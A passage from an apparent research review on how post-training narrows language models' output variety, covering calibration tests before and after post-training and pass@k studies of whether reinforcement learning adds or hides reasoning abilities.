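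The researchers then paired answers of similar quality and labelled the more unusual one as preferred. An answer counted as unusual if it was far from its nearest neighbour in embedding space. Finally, they trained the post-trained model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. The table shows how many different kinds of answer the models gave in ten samples on NoveltyBench, which groups answers by usefulness:

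| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, told to be original | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap. The base scores include some empty and incoherent answers, so ReDiPO may have recovered a larger share of the useful variety. For example, after ordinary DPO, Llama answered "boxing" all ten times it was asked to name a combat sport. After ReDiPO, it also named wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

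Performance dropped only slightly for Qwen and Olmo, but Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in all three models.

Samuel and colleagues also trained Llama with ordinary DPO, using pairs chosen for quality alone, and its score fell from 5.2 to 3.7. Their own method uses the same algorithm, so the choice of pairs decided whether DPO narrowed or broadened the model. When they picked pairs at random for Olmo, the score barely moved, so training on the rewritten base answers wasn't enough without a preference for the unusual ones.

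The test prompts came from a separate benchmark, so the model can't have memorised new answers to them. It had to draw on what it already knew, which suggests that post-training had suppressed those answers without erasing them. Suppression also explains why telling the model to be original had so little effect here, although asking for several answers at once, as in verbalized sampling, often brings out more. None of the ablations left out the base model's answers, so it is unclear whether those answers are necessary or whether the post-trained model's own rare answers would be enough.

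Methods that alter weights or internal activity support the same conclusion. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) had six post-trained models list unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output, and steering the weights reduced that share by ten percentage points.

These experiments don't rule out that post-training erases very rare answers. Combat sports and monsters for a game appear many times in a model's training data. An idea that a base model produces once in 100,000 samples might not survive post-training, and ten samples per prompt would be too few to show whether it did.

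### How both main studies can be right

Fortier and colleagues trace the narrowness to pretraining, and Springer and colleagues trace it to post-training data. The two results are compatible if a base model's variety comes both from the different sorts of document it could write after a bare prompt and from the range of content each sort allows.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to write any of four kinds of document. In each kind, it uses a different one of four metaphors 80% of the time and divides the other 20% equally among the other three. Across all the documents, the four metaphors are equally common, so the effective number of metaphors (of order 2) is 4. Training that only makes the model always write one kind of document reduces this number to about 1.5, even though the frequencies of the metaphors within each kind haven't changed.

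Fortier and colleagues mainly observed this first process. Their greeting fixed the kind of document without any training, and the base model became about as concentrated as the fine-tuned one. Springer and colleagues' SimpleStories test isolates the second process, in which narrow examples reduce the range of content. The five to seven sandwiches are a small example of this second process.

The comparison doesn't support the more sweeping conclusions on either side. Fine-tuning can introduce a favourite, as the repeated sandwiches and the avoidance of round numbers show. ReDiPO recovered more than half of the measured gap with an intervention after pretraining, although Fortier and colleagues suggest that such interventions may not be enough to reduce convergence. Springer and colleagues compared post-trained models with base models prompted only with "Once upon a time". Part of that gap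 probably reflects the base models' uncertainty about whether the text was a fairy tale, a parody or a school exercise. No change to the SFT data would preserve that kind of variety in a model trained to act as an assistant.

Nobody has yet measured, on the same task, how much narrowing post-training creates and how much it brings out. A researcher could give Springer and colleagues' base models a range of assistant-style openings, measure the diversity of their stories under each, and compare the results with stories from copies fine-tuned on 5, 14 and 48 topics. Any loss of diversity beyond what the openings produce would be due to training.

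## Tests of calibration before and after post-training

People often decide how far to trust a model's answer by asking the question again. The answer seems more reliable if 16 samples all name the same city than if they name eight different ones. Narrowing, whatever its cause, makes samples agree more often, so agreement becomes misleading unless the model is also right more often. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

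### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort questions into bins by the model's confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's points fall below it, and an underconfident model's points rise above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m contains n_m of the N questions, then

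ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model answers half the questions with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that ECE can be deceptively low when confidence hardly varies. A model that is 70% confident on every question, and right on 70% of them, has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

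### Semantic confidence as a Hill number

Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by sampling. Semantic confidence is the share of a model's answers to a question that fall in the most common class of meaning. It is the reciprocal of the Hill number of order infinity:

semantic confidence = max p = 1/D_∞

In the worked example, the base model gives its most common kind of answer 30% of the time and the post-trained model gives its own 90% of the time. These frequencies are the models' semantic confidence. Any training that lowers D_∞ therefore raises semantic confidence by definition. Such training harms calibration only if accuracy doesn't rise with confidence.

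Accuracy here means how often the most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives 16 identical answers to every question and is right on 70% of the questions. Its confidence is always 1, so every question falls in the top bin, and the ECE is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An equally repetitive model that was right on every question would have an ECE of 0.

Calibration is therefore relevant to the dispute over error removal. Confidence and accuracy can rise together when post-training replaces wrong answers with right ones, but only confidence rises when it just concentrates probability on the answer that was already most common. Training can also turn eight different wrong answers into one wrong answer repeated eight times. A diversity score would count this as fewer kinds of error, but the user would no longer see the disagreement between answers that warned they might be wrong.

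### Multiple-choice tests since GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams designed for humans, so the loss of calibration didn't come with a general gain in accuracy. OpenAI published too little about the training to show which stage was responsible.

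Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the test on six open models. They ran each post-trained version with and without its chat template, to separate the effect of training from that of the format:

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template |
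|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In every pair, accuracy improved but calibration got worse. The template accounts for about a sixth of the average increase in ECE, so most of the increase comes from the change in the weights.

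Gemma 3 4B is about as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be, since a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options, on which such a model would score only 0.21, so the published figures seem to cover just the top answer.)

Some overconfidence is unrelated to variety. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models how likely a given answer was to be right, presenting it as either the model's own answer or the user's. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own.

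Base models were also poorly calibrated when they had to state their confidence as a percentage, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, even though the probabilities they assign to answers are well calibrated.

### Why text prediction might calibrate meanings

In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is a single token, and pretraining directly penalises a model for wrong token probabilities. Calibration is harder to explain on open-ended questions, because the same answer can take many forms and the training loss isn't defined in terms of meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step argument for why a base model might still be calibrated over meanings.

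Nakkiran and colleagues first show that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Suppose that on the questions where a model is 70% confident, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in its top class by 0.64 and rescaling would reduce its confidence to 60%. The part of its cross-entropy that depends on the top class would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal with respect to adjustments that depend only on its confidence. They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.

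The second step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible, and developers stop pretraining before the loss on new text begins to rise. An earlier theorem supports a related, weaker claim about neural networks, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models.

It remains to show when the adjustment is easy. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. For each possible next token, let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next. The adjusted probability of the token is then proportional to

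p(token) × [1 + (f − 1) × g]

where f is the factor for the whole class, here 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. If it is "Lyon", g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. "The" could begin a sentence that gives either answer, so if its g is 0.7, its multiplier is about 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" has become less likely, "Lyon" has become more likely and "The" is unchanged.

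The model can make this correction only if it can work out g and its overall confidence before writing the answer. It needs to know how often it would give each of its own answers, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could calculate the adjusted probabilities from these quantities, so the correction is simple to represent, though training may not find it.

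If the argument is right, base models that answer directly should be well calibrated. The argument doesn't cover models after DPO or reinforcement learning, because these methods don't minimise cross-entropy on example text. It also implies worse calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

To test the central condition, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The largest errors occurred with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test is demanding because it needs no answer key, but it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from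 one model family.

### Base and post-trained models on open questions

The main experiment has over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. There were four question sets:

- GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition mathematics
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models

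Each prompt began with five example questions and answers. The examples led the model to answer in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bin boundaries.

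Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than others. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

Reasoning made even base models miscalibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. If the right answer makes up 55% of a model's samples and the rest are scattered over many wrong numbers, the most common answer is right, although semantic confidence is only 55%. Base models showed this pattern on GSM8K. Post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence either. With reasoning, post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K, though they were overconfident on the harder competition problems.

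Nakkiran and colleagues also compared Mistral 7B, a base model, with two versions of Zephyr built on it, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was much worse. This fits the theory, because SFT minimises cross-entropy and DPO doesn't. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the theory's guarantee for SFT applies to questions like those in the training data.

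Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, reached a different conclusion about SFT. They found that every post-training stage of Olmo 2, including SFT, made calibration worse on TriviaQA. But they measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in a single answer. If a model gives 0.99 to each word of "The capital of France is" and 0.5 to "Paris", the average is 0.91, although the model gave the fact itself a probability of only 0.5. SFT teaches a regular style, which could raise this average without making sampled answers agree more often, so both results may be right.

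Tan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the post-trained model writes the answer and its base model supplies the token probabilities. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches, ECE was still between 0.23 and 0.32. Some of the improvement may come from style, since a base model probably assigns lower probability to an assistant's phrasing and so gives every answer a lower score.

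The post-trained weights may also retain some of the lost information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' internal activity that correspond to confidence. It used them to raise or lower post-trained models' stated confidence, so post-training had evidently not erased them.

There is still little direct evidence that narrowing causes overconfidence. The calibration studies use questions with right answers, while most studies of narrowing use stories, metaphors and other open-ended tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found no earlier work relating variety of wording to stated confidence or calibration. The link through the Hill number is exact, but only for variety among answer classes on the same questions.

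### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues extended these tests to long answers on science and mathematics. In their first experiment, they measured the probabilities that up to 20 base, post-trained and reasoning models assigned to answer labels. Many of the post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one label, whether or not it was right. The researchers call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. A developer can correct a model that gives 90% instead of 70% by rescaling its scores, but rescaling helps little if the model gives almost the same score to every answer it chooses.

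Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and produced polarized probabilities. The reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 covered several options, and these models were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain the split, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test this.

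The second experiment used 685,000 answers from 12 post-trained and reasoning models. The answers' average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Measuring confidence by agreement among ten sampled answers worked, and was well calibrated across models and question sets. Asking a model for its confidence did not work, nor did two methods based on token probabilities.

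This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that many post-trained models are overconfident by a similar measure. One possible reason is that long reasoning adds variation, since ten samples can reason in different ways and reach different answers in doubtful cases. The test design may also matter, because on multiple-choice questions the models judged each of the four options separately as right or wrong. A model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, so high agreement between samples is easier to justify than on an open question.

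The main summary score is also lenient, because it is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always half the confidence. The researchers also include reliability diagrams, which support their conclusion better than the correlation. But they left base models out of this experiment because base models couldn't do the task well enough. The results therefore show that agreement can still be informative after post-training, but not whether post-training made it less informative.

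### Training calibration back in

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards does not reward a model for expressing doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked calibration while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On a set of competition problems, an error score that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They offer a proof that maximising the training reward puts all the probability on a single text, but any mixture of correct answers would earn the same reward. They argue more convincingly that a model that has become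 certain on its training problems will tend to be certain on similar new ones, including those it gets wrong.

The simplest repair is to reward honest statements of confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence that the model states, a method called RLCR uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out. For an answer that is right with probability 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is smallest at c = 0.7. The model that gives 16 identical answers could therefore be perfectly calibrated if it stated 70% each time. Stated confidence doesn't require any variety among the answers.

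Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy compared with ordinary training. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals when a model is overconfident, and avoid it by using separate rewards for the reasoning and the stated confidence. Their method reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, while about matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also separates reasoning from confidence, which it reads from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, and reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming.

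Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train the distribution of answers instead of a stated number. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each question and rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. If a is the share of the other seven answers that agree with a given answer, the reward is

- 1 + λa if the answer is right
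- λ(1 − a) if it is wrong

where λ sets the weight of the calibration part. Suppose λ is 1, three answers are right and five are wrong. Each right answer earns 1 + 2/7, or 1.29. A wrong answer earns 1 if all five wrong answers differ, but only 0.43 if they are the same. Training thus discourages the model from repeating one mistake.

The researchers trained three post-trained models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and three other sets of questions:

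| Model | ECE before | ECE, ordinary RLVR | ECE, CSR | AUROC before | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

CSR reduced ECE by between 35% and 57%, and AUROC also rose, so the models didn't just become less confident about everything. However, CSR models were somewhat less accurate than those trained with ordinary RLVR. On HotpotQA, Llama was right 19% of the time before training, 31% after ordinary RLVR and 27% after CSR. With the calibration reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can get a high reward by giving many different wrong answers.

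Ordinary RLVR hardly changed average ECE here, and on HotpotQA it reduced Llama's ECE from 0.295 to 0.257 as accuracy rose. This is another sign that reward training doesn't always harm calibration.

In the paper, "Base" means the unmodified post-trained model, so the results don't show whether CSR makes a model as well calibrated as its pretrained version. Yu and colleagues measure confidence as exp(−Shannon entropy), which is 1/D₁, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues use 1/D_∞. If 70% of a model's samples give one answer and 30% another, its confidence is 0.54 by the first measure and 0.70 by the second, so ECE figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

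### Questions with no single right answer

All these tests need an answer key. Müller and colleagues chose structured questions because disagreements among judges would be hard to separate from errors in a model's confidence. When someone asks for a metaphor about time or a view on a disputed law, semantic confidence still measures how concentrated the answers are, but there is no accuracy to compare it with.

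Treating the majority view as correct would reward a model for losing diversity. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to each question in a set and 40% would answer no. A model that always says yes with 100% confidence would be scored as 100% accurate and have an ECE of 0, although it never gives the answer that 40% of people would give.

A better standard is the distribution of human answers. The researcher could draw one person's answer at random for each question and use it as the reference answer. The model that always says yes would then match it only 60% of the time, giving it an ECE of 0.4, while a model that says yes in 60% of its samples would have an ECE of 0. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' definition, in which the reference answer is a random draw from a distribution.

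ECE would still depend only on the most common answer, so a model that says yes 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time would also score 0. A measure that compares the whole distributions, such as total variation distance, avoids this. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's answer frequencies and people's. It is 0 for a model that matches people exactly, and 0.4 for both the model that always says yes and the one that sometimes refuses.

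The researcher must also decide which people to compare the model with and whether the model should match them. Many people believe wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, so a model that matched them would repeat their misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail there for a related reason: the questions aren't typical of the text that base models learn from. A model shouldn't match people when a user asks for a random integer, because people have favourite numbers and the user wants every number to be equally likely. An assistant may also describe a split in opinion within one answer, which a test that sorts answers into yes or no couldn't classify.

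## Tests of whether lost variety hides knowledge and abilities

A post-trained model that gives the same answer 16 times may be unable to give another, or it may have knowledge and abilities that the samples don't show. Getting a model to show what it doesn't show by default is called elicitation. Elicitation matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities wants to find the ones that a determined user could bring out.

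The hardest form of the task is eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model internally represents as true when its answers may not reflect it. A model might repeat a popular misconception because most of its training text does, or because human raters preferred it, even if its internal activity differs between the true claim and the false one.

An answer that doesn't turn up in a handful of samples could be missing for different reasons:

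- The model gives it rarely, so a researcher who draws enough samples will find it.
- The model gives it only under another prompt, so more samples under the first prompt may never find it.
- The model represents it internally but doesn't say it under any prompt. Finding it then takes further training or a look at the model's internal activity.

### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers look for rare answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

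pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's benchmark score is its average over the problems. Suppose a base model has a probability p = 0.05 of solving each problem in a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is about 96%. A post-trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70% at every k, so the base model overtakes it at k = 24.

The curves cross because extra attempts help only on problems where success is possible but uncertain. A base model with a high pass@64 isn't necessarily more useful, since someone still has to recognise the right answer among 64 attempts. Guessing also raises the score, and a model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@16 of 99%.

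### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR adds abilities. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. They sampled at temperature 0.6 on six sets of problems, from school exercises to competition questions.

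The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, sometimes by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the trained model solved hardly any problems that the base model never solved. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that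 the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to their tokens.

The perplexity result is weak support, because it comes from only two problems and averages over tokens. A base model can assign a reasonable probability to each step of a solution and still almost never generate the whole solution. Pass@k directly tests whether the base model can reach a correct answer, by checking whether at least one of k samples is correct.

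Other training can raise pass@k above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues found this in a Qwen model that had been through SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. A base model's pass@k therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what post-training can achieve. RLVR also left much of the base model's potential unused. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

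Yue and colleagues gave the base models no example solutions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, found that such examples can change base models' mathematics scores substantially, and that longer examples generally raise the scores. Some of the gain that Yue and colleagues measured at k = 1 may therefore come from a prompt that didn't suit the base models. Their tests on programs and images started from models that had already had other post-training, so only the mathematics results compare true base models with trained ones.

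### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that spreads its errors over many numbers is therefore more likely to be right by luck than a post-trained model that repeats one wrong number.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model's correct answers came from sound reasoning. For 24 of the 25 school maths problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, at least one correct solution had sound reasoning. After excluding one unclear case, the same was true of five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved.

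Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training data ended.

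The advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. It checked the reasoning for completeness as well as accuracy, so it may have rejected some terse but valid solutions from the base model. The result shows that lucky guesses can produce a crossing, but it covers only one pair of models, and the hand checks suggest that luck doesn't explain every rare success.

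### Longer training and better statistics

Another reply is that the reinforcement learning was too short. ProRL's developers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long on several types of task and reported that this expanded what it could solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested ProRL on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data of a related model, with 128 attempts at each. ProRL led its starting model by 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128, so long training hadn't prevented the crossover on these problems.

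Two larger models, with 7 billion parameters, showed no reliable loss at any k up to 128, so a crossing isn't inevitable. The comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but none of these pairs starts from a pure base model, because every starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Yang also found that the evidence for many published crossings is weaker than it looks. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated a confidence band for the whole curve, and counted a crossing only if the RLVR model clearly led at some k and clearly trailed at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models tested at the usual token limits, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing many models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.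 The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of those crossings could have been due to chance.

A test that finds no crossing isn't good evidence that there was none. Yang estimates that one of ProRL's tests, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss. Adding more problems would have improved that chance more than adding more attempts at the same ones.

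The result can also depend on the token limit, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model failed to finish 31% of its attempts, and its trained version failed to finish 12%. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit. They crossed within the margin of error at 16,000 tokens and clearly at 32,000.

The cleanest comparison uses one true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four copies with GRPO and one with SFT on worked solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. The table shows results for one of the GRPO models, except for the number of different answers, which covers all four and comes from a separate set of 1,000 problems.

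| Model | Pass@1 compared with base | Pass@4,096 compared with base | Different final answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 18.2 |
| GRPO | +23 points | −0.6 points | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| SFT | +12 points | +0.8 points | 8.6 |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind, though the crossing was statistically clear for only one. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the base model, a very small loss compared with their gain at k = 1. The SFT model gave fewer than half as many different answers as the base model but solved more problems, so most of the variety it lost must have been errors or solutions it didn't need.

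### Problems that a trained model stops solving

Yang's data suggest that an average loss of 2 points reflects a few problems becoming nearly impossible, rather than every hard problem becoming slightly harder. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

ProRL failed all 128 attempts on 33 of the 1,060 competition problems, although its starting model had solved each of the 33 at least once. Yang shows that the crossing disappears without these problems. At k = 128 this is true by definition, because excluding them removes every problem that counts as a loss. ProRL almost always finished its answer on these problems, and more than half its attempts across these problems and those of a similar model ended in the problem's most common wrong answer.

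Yang then tried to recover the right answers by giving ProRL the start of a correct solution from the earlier model. The first 128 tokens never led to the right answer, and the first 4,096, nearly the whole solution, did so in only 17% of attempts. On one problem, ProRL generated the crucial step, then text casting doubt on it, and finally its usual wrong answer.

These abilities are much harder to recover than the names of combat sports that returned after ReDiPO's extra preference training. But the test covered only nine problems and one kind of prompt. A little more training on similar problems would help show whether they are gone or only hard to elicit.

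### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses must occur under certain assumptions. In the paper's mathematical model, each attempt picks a solution strategy at random, with the same probabilities on every problem. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@3 is 88%. If training makes the model use A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79%, but pass@3 falls to 81% because each attempt at a problem that needs B now has only a 1% chance of success.

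Liu proves that if each strategy has some problems that only it can solve, any update that raises pass@1 makes at least one problem harder. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the updated model at large k.

The crucial assumption is that the choice of strategy doesn't depend on the problem. A language model's answer does depend on the problem, so the model could learn to use B where B works. Liu shows that the trade-off disappears in the ideal case where training adjusts the strategies for each problem separately. Real models fall between these two cases because they can distinguish many problems but use the same parameters for all of them. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model can solve also assumes a fixed list of strategies, with no way to discover new ones or combine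 existing ones.

In practice, Li and colleagues' rehearsal method improved both measures, which is compatible with Liu's theorem if ordinary RLVR loses more pass@k than necessary.

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest AI systems now solve far harder problems, but their developers haven't released the base models, so outside researchers can't test whether a base model would have reached the same solution once in a thousand attempts or never. Without that test, these systems' results can't show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

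### Better answers from a base model without training

Pass@k relies on an outside checker to pick out the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested whether a base model's own probabilities could do this instead. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and samples from the resulting distribution. The typicality bias of human raters has an effect of the same form on a model, but this method involves no training.

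Lowering the temperature is similar but works one token at a time. Suppose a model can give three answers. One has probability 0.44 and its own opening word, and the other two have probability 0.28 each and share an opening word. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the first opening word a 55% chance. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words gives it only 38%, because the probabilities of the other two answers are added together before squaring.

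Nobody can list every possible answer to a problem, so Karan and Du approximate the target in steps:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the two versions, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each. It keeps the new version if it comes out ahead, and sometimes even if it doesn't.
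4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

The table compares this "power sampling" with ordinary sampling and with GRPO, which Karan and Du applied only to mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
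| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics, so the base models were already capable of most of what GRPO added there. A low temperature alone produced 77% of power sampling's gain for the first model and 63% for the second. The base models' ordinary scores therefore greatly understated their ability. The problems are old enough that Qwen may have seen some of them in pretraining, which Wen, Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out.

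Karan and Du report their largest lead over GRPO, about 60 points on HumanEval, with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. This lead is less impressive than its size suggests, because the model was already post-trained and GRPO lowered its score from 21% to 13%.

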